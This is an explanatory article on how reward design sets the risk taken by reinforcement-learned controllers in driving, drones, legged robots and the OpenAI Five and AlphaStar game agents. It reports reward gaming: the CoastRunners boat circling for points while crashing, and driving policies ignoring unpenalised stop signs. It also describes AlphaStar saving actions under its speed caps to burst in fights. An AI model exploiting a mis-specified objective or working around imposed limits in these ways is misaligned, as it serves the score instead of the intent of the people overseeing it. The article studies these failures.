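# Risk-taking by reinforcement-learned control policies in games, driving and robotics

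## How a reward sets the risk a trained policy takes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical score called the reward. Over the past decade, engineers have used it to train controllers for video games, racing cars, drones, simulated fighter aircraft, legged robots and road vehicles, and several of these controllers have matched or beaten expert humans. Engineers rarely program the level of risk directly, such as how close a drone flies to the edge of a gate or how late a car brakes. It results from which behavior earns reward, the training conditions, and any limits engineers place on the finished controller.

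### Policies, returns and simulated practice

Training produces a policy, a function that turns what the agent observes into its next action. Nowadays this function is almost always a neural network. For a road car, the observations might be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and the action a steering angle and an acceleration. After each action the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The rewards from one attempt at the task, called an episode, add up to the return. Chance affects every episode, so the same policy can earn a high return in one and a low return in the next. Training therefore adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode could go.

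Most training also discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every step of delay, so the return becomes R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on. Lee (2026), in the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, stresses that this factor is part of the objective. Discounting affects risk because it makes later penalties count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten decisions a second, a crash penalty ten seconds away carries about 37% of its full weight.

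A beginner policy acts almost at random and has to crash many times before it learns not to. Learning to drive this way takes far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads, as Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen note in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), so they trained in a simulator. One of their policies went through 630 years' worth of driving in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. The traffic came from self-play, meaning that copies of the policy drove the other vehicles too. Each episode put 32 copies on a small patch of a map of Tartu, Estonia, and each copy had its own randomly drawn reward weights, so some avoided collisions above all else and others largely ignored them.

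In robotics and driving, the algorithm that turns this experience into a better policy is usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced. PPO runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and records every action, along with the probability the policy gave it. A second network, the critic, predicts the return from each situation. If the rewards that followed an action exceed the prediction, the action has a positive advantage A, and PPO adjusts the policy to make it more likely. Actions whose rewards fall short of the prediction become less likely. After a few passes over the batch, PPO discards the data and collects more.

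What distinguishes PPO is a brake on each adjustment. Let ρ be the new probability of a recorded action divided by its old probability. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A ),

where "clip" holds ρ inside the stated range. With ε = 0.2, a good action earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely, so the algorithm has no reason to push it further on that batch. The brake keeps learning stable. It has no bearing on how dangerous the learned behaviour is, and Lee warns that clipping is neither a hard bound on policy change nor a safety guarantee. A policy can arrive at reckless driving in small, stable steps if reckless driving pays.

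### The expected-return argument

Suppose a risky overtake gains 1 point if it succeeds and loses 20 if it ends in a crash. A policy that maximizes expected return should attempt it whenever (1 − p) × 1 is greater than p × 20, which means whenever the crash chance p is below about 4.8%. It gives the crash no extra weight beyond the 20-point penalty. Economists call this rule risk-neutral. *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2013) contrasts it with the preference of a risk-averse investor, who chooses a bank account with low, guaranteed interest over a stock that might return more. Standard reinforcement learning would choose the stock if its expected return were higher. Researchers have developed other objectives that weigh rare disasters more heavily, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, lists them among the possible remedies.

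Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned the argument into a test for published reward functions. They compared three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway there, and one in which the car never leaves its parking space. A sensible reward should at least rank staying parked above a certain crash. Of the nine reward functions for which they could do the sum, seven ranked the crash higher. They then worked out, for each function, the crash rate at which driving becomes no better than staying parked. None of the nine demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would still have approved a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, where a real-world standard hardly applies.)

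Rewards in more recent papers give similar results. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a reward of +100 for arriving and −50 for a collision. If only those two terms count and a parked car scores zero, driving has a higher expected reward than staying parked until the chance of a crash reaches two in three. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets +25 for success, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, so the break-even chance is 71% for hitting a vehicle and 62.5% for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. These figures cover only the terminal rewards. Other reward terms or parts of the training method can also discourage collisions, and a policy with a safe way to arrive will still choose it over a dangerous one.

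Such mild penalties make it easier for a policy to start learning. An untrained policy crashes constantly, and under a heavy penalty it may correctly learn that its best option is not to move. A penalty mild enough to prevent this is probably too mild for a policy that already drives well. Knox and colleagues accept that heavy penalties can hinder early learning, but they reject keeping the penalty low permanently. They suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

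The expected return also depends on what can go wrong during training. In a textbook exercise, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. It loses 1 point per step and 100 for a fall, and 10% of the time it moves at random. A learning algorithm that ignores these random moves when it values routes learns the shortest path, along the cliff edge. An algorithm that accounts for them learns a longer path farther from the edge. Keeping a safety margin therefore increases the expected return only if training includes accidents that the margin prevents. Engineers can add some of the uncertainty that training lacks through domain randomization, which varies the simulator's physics or sensing during training so that the policy can cope with conditions it cannot know exactly.

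### Harm that carries no cost

Training gives a policy no reason to avoid a harm that does not reduce its reward. The best-known example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat-racing game CoastRunners gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress around it. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

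In road driving, Sisask and colleagues did not penalize their policies for running stop signs, because their map of Tartu did not distinguish stop signs from the much more common yield signs. They then tested the policies in CARLA, a driving simulator whose benchmarks do count stop-sign violations, and found many. They watched recordings of 117 violations. In 62% of them, there was no other vehicle that the car needed to respond to. In another 24%, the car yielded to someone but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The policies had mostly learned to avoid collisions, which reduced their reward, but had not learned to obey stop signs, because running one carried no penalty.

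A simulator can leave out a danger, just as a reward can. In the same project's early experiments, the cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, because nothing in the simulated physics prevented it. Cornering speed carried no risk until the researchers added a limit on tyre friction.

### An illustration: speed, skill and crash chance

A more skilful policy is not necessarily safer, as a toy calculation shows. The numbers are invented, and only the shapes of the curves matter. An imaginary racer with skill s drives laps at speed v. Its chance of crashing on a lap, p, rises with speed and falls with skill. For each level of skill, training finds the speed with the highest expected return.

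**(a) A fixed crash penalty and a steep crash curve.** Suppose a racer with skill s, driving at speed v, crashes on a lap with probability p = e^(v − s), and the policy maximizes v − 20p. At the best speed, the gain from a small increase in speed equals the increase in the expected crash penalty. Because the curve is exponential, p rises with speed at a rate equal to p itself, so 1 = 20p and the crash chance is 5% at any skill level. A racer with s = 10 drives at about 7 and one with s = 20 drives at about 17, so the added skill goes entirely into speed and both crash on one lap in twenty.

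**(b) The same penalty and a gentler curve.** Let p = (v/s)^4 and keep the objective v − 20p. The crash chance rises with speed at the rate 4p/v. The objective is highest where 20 times this rate equals 1, which gives p = v/80, so the higher the racer's best speed, the more risk it should accept. Doubling s from 10 to 20 raises the best speed from 5 to 12.6 and the crash chance at that speed from 6.25% to 15.7%.

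**(c) A crash that also forfeits the lap.** The crash chance is again p = e^(v − s), but a crash now wipes out the lap's reward and also deducts 9 points, so the objective is (1 − p)v − 9p. The best crash chance is then 1/(v + 10). A more skilful racer earns more per lap and has more to lose in a crash, so the same doubling of skill lowers the crash chance from 5.8% to 3.7%.

| Case | Best speed, s = 10 → 20 | Best crash chance, s = 10 → 20 | Expected impact energy per lap |
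|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Fixed penalty, steep curve | 7.0 → 17.0 | 5% → 5% | 5.9 times higher |
| (b) Fixed penalty, gentler curve | 5.0 → 12.6 | 6.25% → 15.7% | 16 times higher |
| (c) Crash forfeits the lap | 7.2 → 16.7 | 5.8% → 3.7% | 3.5 times higher |

As a policy improves, its chance of crashing can rise, fall or stay the same, depending on how quickly the danger grows with speed and how much reward the policy loses in a crash.

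The last column of the table is based on the assumption that harm grows with impact energy, which increases with the square of speed. On that assumption, even the racer in (c), which crashes less often as it improves, does three and a half times as much expected damage per lap. A record that counts only crashes can therefore improve while the damage gets worse. Knox and colleagues make a related criticism of the miles-per-collision figures sometimes used to judge self-driving cars, because those figures leave out the severity of collisions.

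A well-judged risk can still be high. Every racer in the table takes the optimal risk for its own objective, yet the one in (a) has a 64% chance of crashing at least once in twenty laps. A low risk can also be badly judged, as when a car stays parked, at almost no risk, although someone needs the trip. When a trained policy drives through a gap that a human would refuse, it may be better at estimating p, or it may have been trained on a reward in which p hardly matters, and a successful manoeuvre does not show which.

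### Where restraint comes from

Restraint here means giving up some task performance to make harm less likely or less severe. A policy may show restraint because crashing already lowers its reward for the task, because designers added a penalty, or because a limit outside the policy restricts its actions. The first two produce restraint that the policy learns in training, while an outside limit applies regardless of what the policy has learned.

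When a crash ends the chance to earn more reward, as in case (c), the task itself discourages risk. A drone that hits a gate does not finish the race, so the designer does not need to add a penalty for crashing. This form of restraint is the most likely to strengthen as a policy improves, because a better policy loses more future reward when it crashes.

Designers can also create the same pressure artificially. In *CaT*, Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot under limits on joint torque, foot impact and dozens of other quantities. Whenever the simulated robot broke a limit, the algorithm scaled down all the reward it could still collect, with larger reductions for larger violations. The resulting policy exceeded its torque limits about 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing method. When any violation cut off all future reward, the policies earned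 nothing. A real robot would often have kept going after briefly exceeding a torque limit, so the policy's restraint came from what the designers added rather than from the task itself.

Forfeiting future reward deters an agent only if that reward would be positive in total. An agent that loses 1 point per second with a minute left would save 60 points by crashing, so a crash penalty of 20 would not stop it. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) identifies a related flaw in the scaling method. The scaling shrinks penalties along with rewards, so a robot that badly violates one limit also escapes most of its penalty for other bad behaviour. The paper fixes this by making every reward term zero or positive, rewarding good behaviour instead of penalising bad behaviour.

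An explicit crash penalty is the more familiar addition. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), which trains drones with a multi-agent variant of PPO, rewards passing gates and completing laps and subtracts a term for crashing or leaving the course. According to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the simplest safety term in driving research is likewise a flat deduction for any collision. A flat deduction penalizes a scrape as much as a wreck, so some designers scale the penalty with speed. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the penalty for hitting a wall or another drone proportional to impact speed, and adds a smaller penalty for flying too close to an opponent, even without contact.

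Sisask and colleagues set the collision penalty for cars at C(1 + 0.1v), where v is speed in metres per second and C is a weight between 0 and 1. At the highest weight, a collision costs 2 points at 10 metres per second and 3 points at 20, while each waypoint reached earns 0.25. The car's kinetic energy quadruples between those two speeds, but the penalty rises by only half. Fast crashes are still penalized lightly for the damage they do, though much less lightly than under a flat penalty.

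The remaining source lies outside the policy, in imposed limits and safety layers. An imposed limit is a fixed cap on what the agent may do, such as a maximum thrust, joint torque or number of actions per second. A safety layer is a separate component that checks the policy's commands as it runs and changes or replaces unsafe ones. Lee regards actuator limits and any independent safety monitor as necessary even for a well-trained policy. Training on rare accidents also has statistical problems.

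A cap can also direct gains in skill towards safety. If a rule held the racer in case (a) to a speed of 7, doubling its skill from 10 to 20 would cut its crash chance from 5% to about two in a million, because it could not use the extra skill to go faster. But the cap has to limit the right quantity, and somebody has to think of it beforehand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes that real projects can often rely on hard-coded rules against catastrophic behaviour, but that anticipating every possible failure becomes harder as agents grow more autonomous and their surroundings more complex.

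## OpenAI Five: from risky early fights to selective aggression

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five fight over a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the opposing base. Both sides have a steady stream of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, which march along three lanes towards the enemy. Heroes grow stronger by collecting gold and experience. A hero that loses all its health dies, but it returns after a delay, or at once if the player pays gold for a "buyback". A typical game lasts about 45 minutes.

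From June 2018 to April 2019, OpenAI trained a single policy, OpenAI Five, to play Dota 2, testing it against strong human teams along the way. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, in two straight games. Few projects have left such a long record of how risk-taking changed during training.

### Training and reward

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained the system through self-play, using PPO. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes. The network played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would not forget how to beat strategies it no longer faced. By the OG match it had played about 45,000 years' worth of Dota, according to OpenAI (2019). To simplify the game, OpenAI allowed only 17 of the 117 heroes and banned items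 that let a player control several units at once.

A game takes about 20,000 decisions, so a reward for winning alone shows little about which ones mattered. The designers therefore added shaping rewards, which are smaller rewards for things experienced players regard as progress.

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | +2.25 to +4.5, depending on the tower | Every hero on the team |
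| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Dying | −1 | The hero that died |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6, to offset part of the large gold and experience reward | The hero that made the kill |
| Gaining gold | +0.006 per unit | The hero that gained it |
| Losing or regaining health | Up to 2 for the whole health bar | The hero concerned |

The algorithm subtracted the enemy team's average reward from each hero's own, so that one side could gain only if the other lost. Every reward except the one for winning also shrank by 40% per ten minutes of game time, because late-game rewards would otherwise have far outweighed the early ones. During training, the heroes went from keeping most of their own rewards to sharing them all equally.

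A hero's death was this system's equivalent of a crash, and the direct penalty for it was small. Destroying even the lowest-value tower gave the five heroes a total of 11.25 points, while a death subtracted 1 point from one hero. Counting only these two rewards, a team could suffer eleven deaths to take a tower and still come out ahead. A death also did indirect harm, because the killers gained gold and experience points and the dead hero earned nothing while it waited to return. This harm depended on the state of the game, and the policy had to learn it through play.

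How much OpenAI Five could learn about delayed losses depended on the discount factor γ. Berner and colleagues express γ as a horizon, the length of one decision step (0.133 seconds) divided by 1 − γ, and they lengthened it from 60 seconds to 840 during training. A loss five minutes away carries less than 1% of its full weight with a 60-second horizon and about 70% with an 840-second one. In a separate experiment, they continued training an already trained agent with longer horizons, and it won more often, up to the longest they tried, 6 to 12 minutes. They did not test whether a longer horizon also made the agent more careful.

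### How the playing style changed

Early in training, the policy forced large group fights instead of gathering resources for later. It won in under 20 minutes when the fights went well, but when opponents avoided them, it fell behind, could not recover and lost, often after more than 45 minutes. Later versions still relied on group fights but chose them better. They pressed hard when they had a large lead and avoided fights to gather resources when they were behind.

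This account is Berner and colleagues' summary of comments by human players, not a measurement. They write that the style is difficult to analyze rigorously and that the shaping rewards probably influenced it. Their list of matches against strong human teams allows a rough check. In August 2018 OpenAI Five won three of these games by surrender in 17 to 25 minutes and lost five in 36 to 52 minutes. That October it beat the professional Team Lithium twice in games of more than 48 minutes, so by then it could win a long game. The pattern fits the players' comments, but eight games is a small sample, and the opponents differed. In one of the August losses, OpenAI had also let the audience pick a deliberately bad set of heroes for its system (OpenAI, 2018).

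Some of the early aggression came from the rules the policy trained under. In normal Dota, a team shares one courier, a vulnerable unit that carries items from the shop to the heroes. Until mid-August 2018, OpenAI's version gave every hero its own invulnerable courier. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) explains that these couriers kept delivering healing items, so heroes could go on attacking when they would normally have had to retreat, and that this produced the system's high-pressure style. Attacking while hurt really was less risky under those rules. OpenAI switched to a single courier only days before the system lost two games at The International, the annual championship, although it did not blame the switch. The Wire's *Dota Redux AI Played Complex Video Game Against Human Pros and Lost* noted that the five heroes seemed reluctant to split up in those games.

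Berner and colleagues had seen the same behavior in training. The heroes tended to gather in one lane and fight whoever came, which brought more reward in the short run but gave up the resources of the other two lanes. The designers responded by assigning heroes to lanes in training games and deducting 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong one, though a later comparison suggested that this made little difference.

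Training could also leave the policy too cautious. Roshan, a neutral monster, was far too strong for the heroes early in training. By the time they were good enough to kill it, they would already have learned never to go near it. The designers avoided this by randomizing Roshan's health between zero and full in training games, so that even a weak team sometimes killed it.

### Attacking with weak heroes

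Human players usually become careful when their hero is low on health, but the final version of OpenAI Five often attacked. Berner and colleagues write that it seemed finely tuned to when an attack was worth the risk. The reward did not directly encourage these attacks, because health was worth more when a hero had little left, with about 0.44 points for the last tenth and only 0.10 for the first tenth lost from full health.

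Better information is a likely reason. At every step the policy received the exact health and position of every unit its team could see. Dotabuff's *What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019) pointed out after the OG match that human players have to estimate how much health an enemy spell will leave them and how long an enemy will take to reach them. A human who retreats early leaves a safety margin for errors in these estimates, and a policy that makes smaller errors needs less margin.

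But the policy could account only for dangers it could observe. For a while, its inputs left out the zones covered by shrapnel, a spell that rains projectiles on a patch of ground. In its first announcement of the system, OpenAI (2018) reported that the heroes learned to walk out of these zones, because their health was falling, but not to avoid entering them.

OpenAI Five also used items and slow-recharging abilities more readily than humans, who tend to save them for a better moment. Dotabuff observed that from about level nine it bought dead heroes back immediately, even when this seemed unnecessary, and sent them to collect more experience. The reward didn't discourage this spending, since heroes earned points for gaining gold and lost none for spending it. A script also restocked healing and other consumable items whenever a hero used one. In a Reddit Q&A, OpenAI team member nadipity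 said that heroes often used up an unwanted delivery immediately, especially when they had no room to carry it. Some of the apparent boldness with items may therefore have been a side effect of the script.

The change over training looks like better judgement of risk. It is weaker evidence of restraint, because avoiding fights when behind was the better way to win and required no trade-off. Frequent gambles also make sense in Dota, where dead heroes come back and a lost fight harms nobody outside the game. Good timing in Dota is therefore no reason to expect caution where the damage is permanent.

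### Limits on reactions and purchases

The Dota 2 engine runs at 30 frames a second. OpenAI Five chose an action on every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, and the game ran on for four more frames while the network worked out its choice. Since a surprise could fall anywhere within a four-frame window, the system took between 5 and 8 frames to respond to it. That is 167 to 267 milliseconds, with an average of 217. Berner and colleagues give about 250 milliseconds as a typical human reaction time to something seen. (They treat reaction time as the main measure of dexterity in Dota, whereas in StarCraft, the game that DeepMind's AlphaStar played, it is the number of actions per minute.)

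The version that OpenAI announced in June 2018 reacted much faster, in about 80 milliseconds. Greg Brockman, one of the project's leaders, explained in The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) that an event waited an average of 1.5 frames for the next observation and the system could respond one frame later. The following month OpenAI slowed the reaction time to 200 milliseconds to bring it closer to human level. It saw no change in play, and attributed the system's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes.

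The slower setting was meant to make the comparison fair and to save computing power, since the game and the network could now run at the same time. Safety was not a reason for it, and nothing suggests that the delay made the policy more careful. Human players still found its counter-moves impossibly quick. According to nadipity, this was less because of its speed than because nothing surprised the system. When both sides raced for something they expected, such as a bonus that appears on a schedule, the human almost always won.

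Hand-written rules controlled item purchases, ability upgrades, the courier and which items a hero kept ready for use. They were mostly left over from the start of the project. The designers gradually handed more decisions to the policy and saw no need to continue once it was superhuman.

OpenAI banned its agents from buying one risky item, Divine Rapier, in order to rescue training. The item is valuable, but it falls to the ground when its owner dies, and an enemy can pick it up. In a second training run, started from scratch in May 2019, the agents got worse at the game as they began to use it. When the designers repeated the run with the item banned, the agents kept improving. Berner and colleagues suspect that the large swings in reward prevented the system from learning to predict its returns. If so, the agents could not reliably judge when the item was worth the risk.

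### The 42 games that humans won

OG killed three heroes in quick succession early in the first game, but the writer gwern noted at the time that OG never put OpenAI Five far enough behind to show whether the system could recover. From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let the public play against the system, partly to find out whether anyone could beat it reliably. OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. The human side abandoned 3,140 of those games, some before play had begun. Excluding the abandoned games, the win rate was 99.0%.

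Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. The first of these wins came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. One team won ten of the 42, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019).

That team won its ten games in a row by avoiding group battles. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* describes how its players spread out over the lanes and attacked buildings instead. They killed OpenAI Five's creeps before these reached the human base, where buildings are much harder to damage without creeps nearby. They used invisibility, which the system handled badly, to escape ambushes and raid buildings. Once they could reach the ancient, they destroyed it quickly with items bought for that purpose, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend it.

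Opponents who avoided fights had also beaten the early versions. Self-play probably explains why this weakness lasted, since a policy that favors group fights will seldom face a team that avoids them when it plays copies of itself. A developer posting as FakePsyho wrote in the Reddit session that OpenAI Five also greatly undervalued its five-hero attack against humans, because in training it had only ever faced opponents that could coordinate as well as it did.

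The ten-game streak probably overstates how easy the system was to beat. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* points out that OpenAI Five did not learn during the event, so a team that found a winning plan could repeat it. Brockman said that nobody had found the kind of easy trick that defeats hand-programmed bots. But the restricted choice of heroes favored OpenAI Five. A commenter in gwern's discussion of the OG match argued that teams usually counter its kind of early group attack by sending fast-moving heroes against undefended buildings, and that the heroes best suited to this were not among the 17 available.

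## AlphaStar: superhuman bursts of speed and the limits placed on them

StarCraft II is a war game played in real time, usually one against one. Each player starts with a small base and a few workers, which gather resources to pay for buildings, soldiers and research. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units, and a player who loses every building loses the game. A StarCraft player commands a whole army, rather than a single hero as in Dota 2, so giving orders quickly is an advantage. When DeepMind, Google's AI company, trained its StarCraft II program, AlphaStar, it had to decide how fast to let the program give orders.

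Players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). Professionals often exceed 300, but many of those actions achieve nothing, such as switching back and forth between two groups of units to keep the fingers warm. A second measure, effective actions per minute, leaves out commands that have no effect, but it relies on a strong assumption about which commands are redundant (Liquipedia, *Actions per Minute*). Raw APM is easy to inflate. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) reports playing about equally well in a normal game at 50 APM and in a game at 130 APM where he made as many pointless clicks as possible.

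### Imitation, then a league of opponents

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaStar. DeepMind first trained a neural network on 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players to predict what a human player would do next. This imitation alone made it better than 84% of players.

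Reinforcement learning then improved the network using a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discounting. Unlike OpenAI Five, which lost a point whenever a hero died, AlphaStar received no direct penalty for losing units, so losses mattered only if they made defeat more likely. The designers also penalized departures from the imitated policy and sometimes rewarded the agents for following a human opening. This kept human strategies in use, since random exploration would almost never discover them.

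Self-play can go in circles when strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It can also leave weaknesses that copies of the same policy never attack, as probably happened with OpenAI Five. To address these problems, DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league, a method researchers have since applied to racing drones. One main agent for each of the game's three races (factions with different units) trained to beat all opponents. "Main exploiters" trained to find weaknesses in the main agents, while "league exploiters" looked for strategies that would defeat the whole league. The league also kept frozen copies of earlier agents as opponents, and had almost 900 of them after 44 days.

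The matchmaking favored difficult opponents. If an agent beat an opponent with probability w, the league chose that opponent in proportion to (1 − w)^p, where a larger p favors hard opponents more strongly. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time comes up 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. An agent that beats most opponents but usually loses to a few therefore faces those few repeatedly.

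In smaller test runs, Vinyals and colleagues found that pure self-play produced an agent nearly as strong as one trained on a mixture of self-play and games against past versions. But the pure self-play agent won an average of only 46% of games against the past version it did worst against, compared with 71% for the agent trained on the mixture. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

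Opponents had already made some gambles ineffective in an earlier league, which produced the agents for the first matches. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the January announcement of the system, reports that agents at first favored "cheesy" strategies, such as very quick attacks meant to win before the other side was ready, but discarded them as training progressed. Later agents built more workers than usual to strengthen their economy, or sacrificed two flying raiders to disrupt the opponent's. The change resembles OpenAI Five's move away from early group fights. In both games, the policy stopped taking risks that no longer helped it win, but still accepted losses that did.

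### The matches of December 2018

AlphaStar played two professionals in private, five games each, and won all ten. It beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch on December 12, 2018 and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz a week later. DeepMind revealed the results on January 24, 2019. Both sides played the Protoss race on a single map. MaNa was one of the ten strongest Protoss players, but TLO normally played another race. A different agent from the league played each game.

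AlphaStar often fought in places a careful human would avoid. PCGamesN noted that in its games against TLO, AlphaStar repeatedly attacked up ramps and did not wall off its base early on. A ramp is a bad place to attack because only a few units can climb it at once, but AlphaStar kept winning these fights, helped by very precise control of its units.

The most disputed game was the fourth against MaNa. AlphaStar had massed Stalkers, mobile units that can learn to teleport a short distance. A player can keep most of a Stalker army alive by teleporting each damaged unit out of range in time, but every rescue takes a separate, accurate command. MaNa had built Immortals, which normally beat Stalkers easily, but AlphaStar split its Stalkers into three groups, attacked from several sides and won. In the forum thread *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), one player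 pointed to the control of Stalkers in three places at once and asked for counts of effective actions instead of "worthless" raw counts.

AlphaStar was less reckless over the whole game than in these fights. MaNa realized afterwards that AlphaStar had never fully committed to an attack and had always kept an economy to fall back on. He had feared an all-out assault, so he defended too much and neglected his own economy.

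MaNa won a rematch during the January broadcast, against a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map as humans do. He repeatedly flew a transport carrying Immortals to the edge of AlphaStar's base. Each time, AlphaStar brought its whole army home, which gave him time to build a stronger army. This version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that had beaten him.

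### How the caps left room for bursts

DeepMind had limited AlphaStar's speed in the December games, using values taken from human play. The game ignored any action that would have exceeded one of four caps: 600 actions per minute (APM) over 5 seconds, 400 over 15, 320 over 30 and 300 over 60. The 5-second cap allowed 50 actions in a 5-second fight. The table converts the other caps to action counts and adds the single cap that DeepMind used later in 2019, 22 actions in any 5 seconds.

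| Window | December 2018 cap | Actions allowed, December 2018 | Actions allowed, later cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 | 22 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 | 66 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 | 132 |
| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 | 264 |

Average APM over a minute is a poor measure of how fast a policy acts in a five-second fight. Under the December caps, a policy that rested for five seconds after every five-second burst could act at the full 600 APM for half of each minute. No cap covered less than five seconds, so the policy could also take all 50 of a burst's actions in its first two or three seconds.

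Human players cannot save up actions in this way, because clicking less in quiet periods does not let their fingers move faster in battle. Korzekwa's replay analysis found that AlphaStar seemed to save much of its allowance for decisive fights. In its second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa averaged 270. Their highest rates over five seconds were 495 APM for AlphaStar and 615 for MaNa. MaNa reached his peak early in the game, while switching between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders, whereas AlphaStar reached its peak while destroying his army.

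The game's own counter passed 1,000 during some fights. This could happen within AlphaStar's caps because the game counts some orders more than once, while DeepMind counted each of the agent's actions once.

### Whether speed or strategy won

DeepMind argued in January that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not faster clicking. It reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, with an average delay of 350 milliseconds between observation and action. During the games AlphaStar could see every visible unit on the map without moving a camera. DeepMind therefore also trained an agent that had to control a camera, and found it almost as strong, by internal ratings, as an agent with the full view.

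Average actions per minute (APM) doesn't capture short bursts of speed. The camera test compared two AlphaStar agents, so it could not show whether bursts had helped against humans. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind clarified that TLO's keyboard settings had inflated his APM and that AlphaStar's effective APM during bursts was sometimes higher than either player's.

For a fairer comparison, Korzekwa looked at 15 games between professionals known for their speed. They often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but usually peaked at 200 to 350 in combat. Excluding wasted clicks and orders to the base, he could not confidently identify any human who exceeded 400 to 450 in combat. AlphaStar's peak combat rate was close to 500 even in the slowest of its five wins against MaNa. Korzekwa concluded that this speed could have substantially influenced the result and was probably why AlphaStar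 won.

He was less sure that anyone could prove it. He had to judge by eye which actions belonged to a fight, and the software he used sometimes got the timing of events wrong by a few seconds. Some fast human sequences are also easier than they look. In one 10-second burst at 600 APM, about a third of the champion Serral's actions came from holding down a key. AlphaStar's commands, by contrast, needed no mouse movement and could not miss.

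TLO said AlphaStar had shown him strategies he had not thought of. In the rematch he won, MaNa copied its habit of building extra workers, so at least one of its ideas worked at human speed. But he attributed his earlier defeats mainly to mechanics, meaning the execution of commands, and had seen few moments when a strategic decision settled a game.

A discussion on the players' forum shows why the two explanations are hard to separate. One contributor to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* argued that AlphaStar had understood better than the humans when a fight was winnable. Another replied that if two equally skilled people took over those fights from the replays, the human professional's side would usually win. Both may be right. Attacking Immortals with Stalkers is a bad risk for a person, but it may have been a good one for AlphaStar, which had learned in training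 what to expect from its own control of the units. Its judgement depended on speed and precision that the caps allowed and its opponents lacked.

### Tighter limits on the public ladder

DeepMind tightened the limits before AlphaStar played the public in the summer of 2019. A monitoring layer between the network and the game now allowed at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any 5 seconds. Moving the camera also counted as an action, according to DeepMind's October post, *AlphaStar* (2019). If both versions counted actions alike, the new cap mainly limited bursts, because the five-second allowance fell by 56% and the one-minute allowance by only 12%.

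The limit of 22 actions every five seconds was still looser than it sounds. One AlphaStar action could select units, choose an ability and pick a target, which the game counts as up to three actions. AlphaStar could therefore make up to 66 actions in five seconds by the game's count.

AlphaStar now had to use the camera. It could still see the position and type of units outside the camera's view if its own forces had them in sight, but other details were hidden and some commands worked only inside the view. It also reacted more slowly than OpenAI Five, which took 217 milliseconds on average. Processing and network delays took about 110 milliseconds, and AlphaStar chose in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could respond late to anything unexpected that happened in between.

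Under these limits, AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. It played anonymously against people who had agreed to take part. The final version won 61 of its 90 games, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*.

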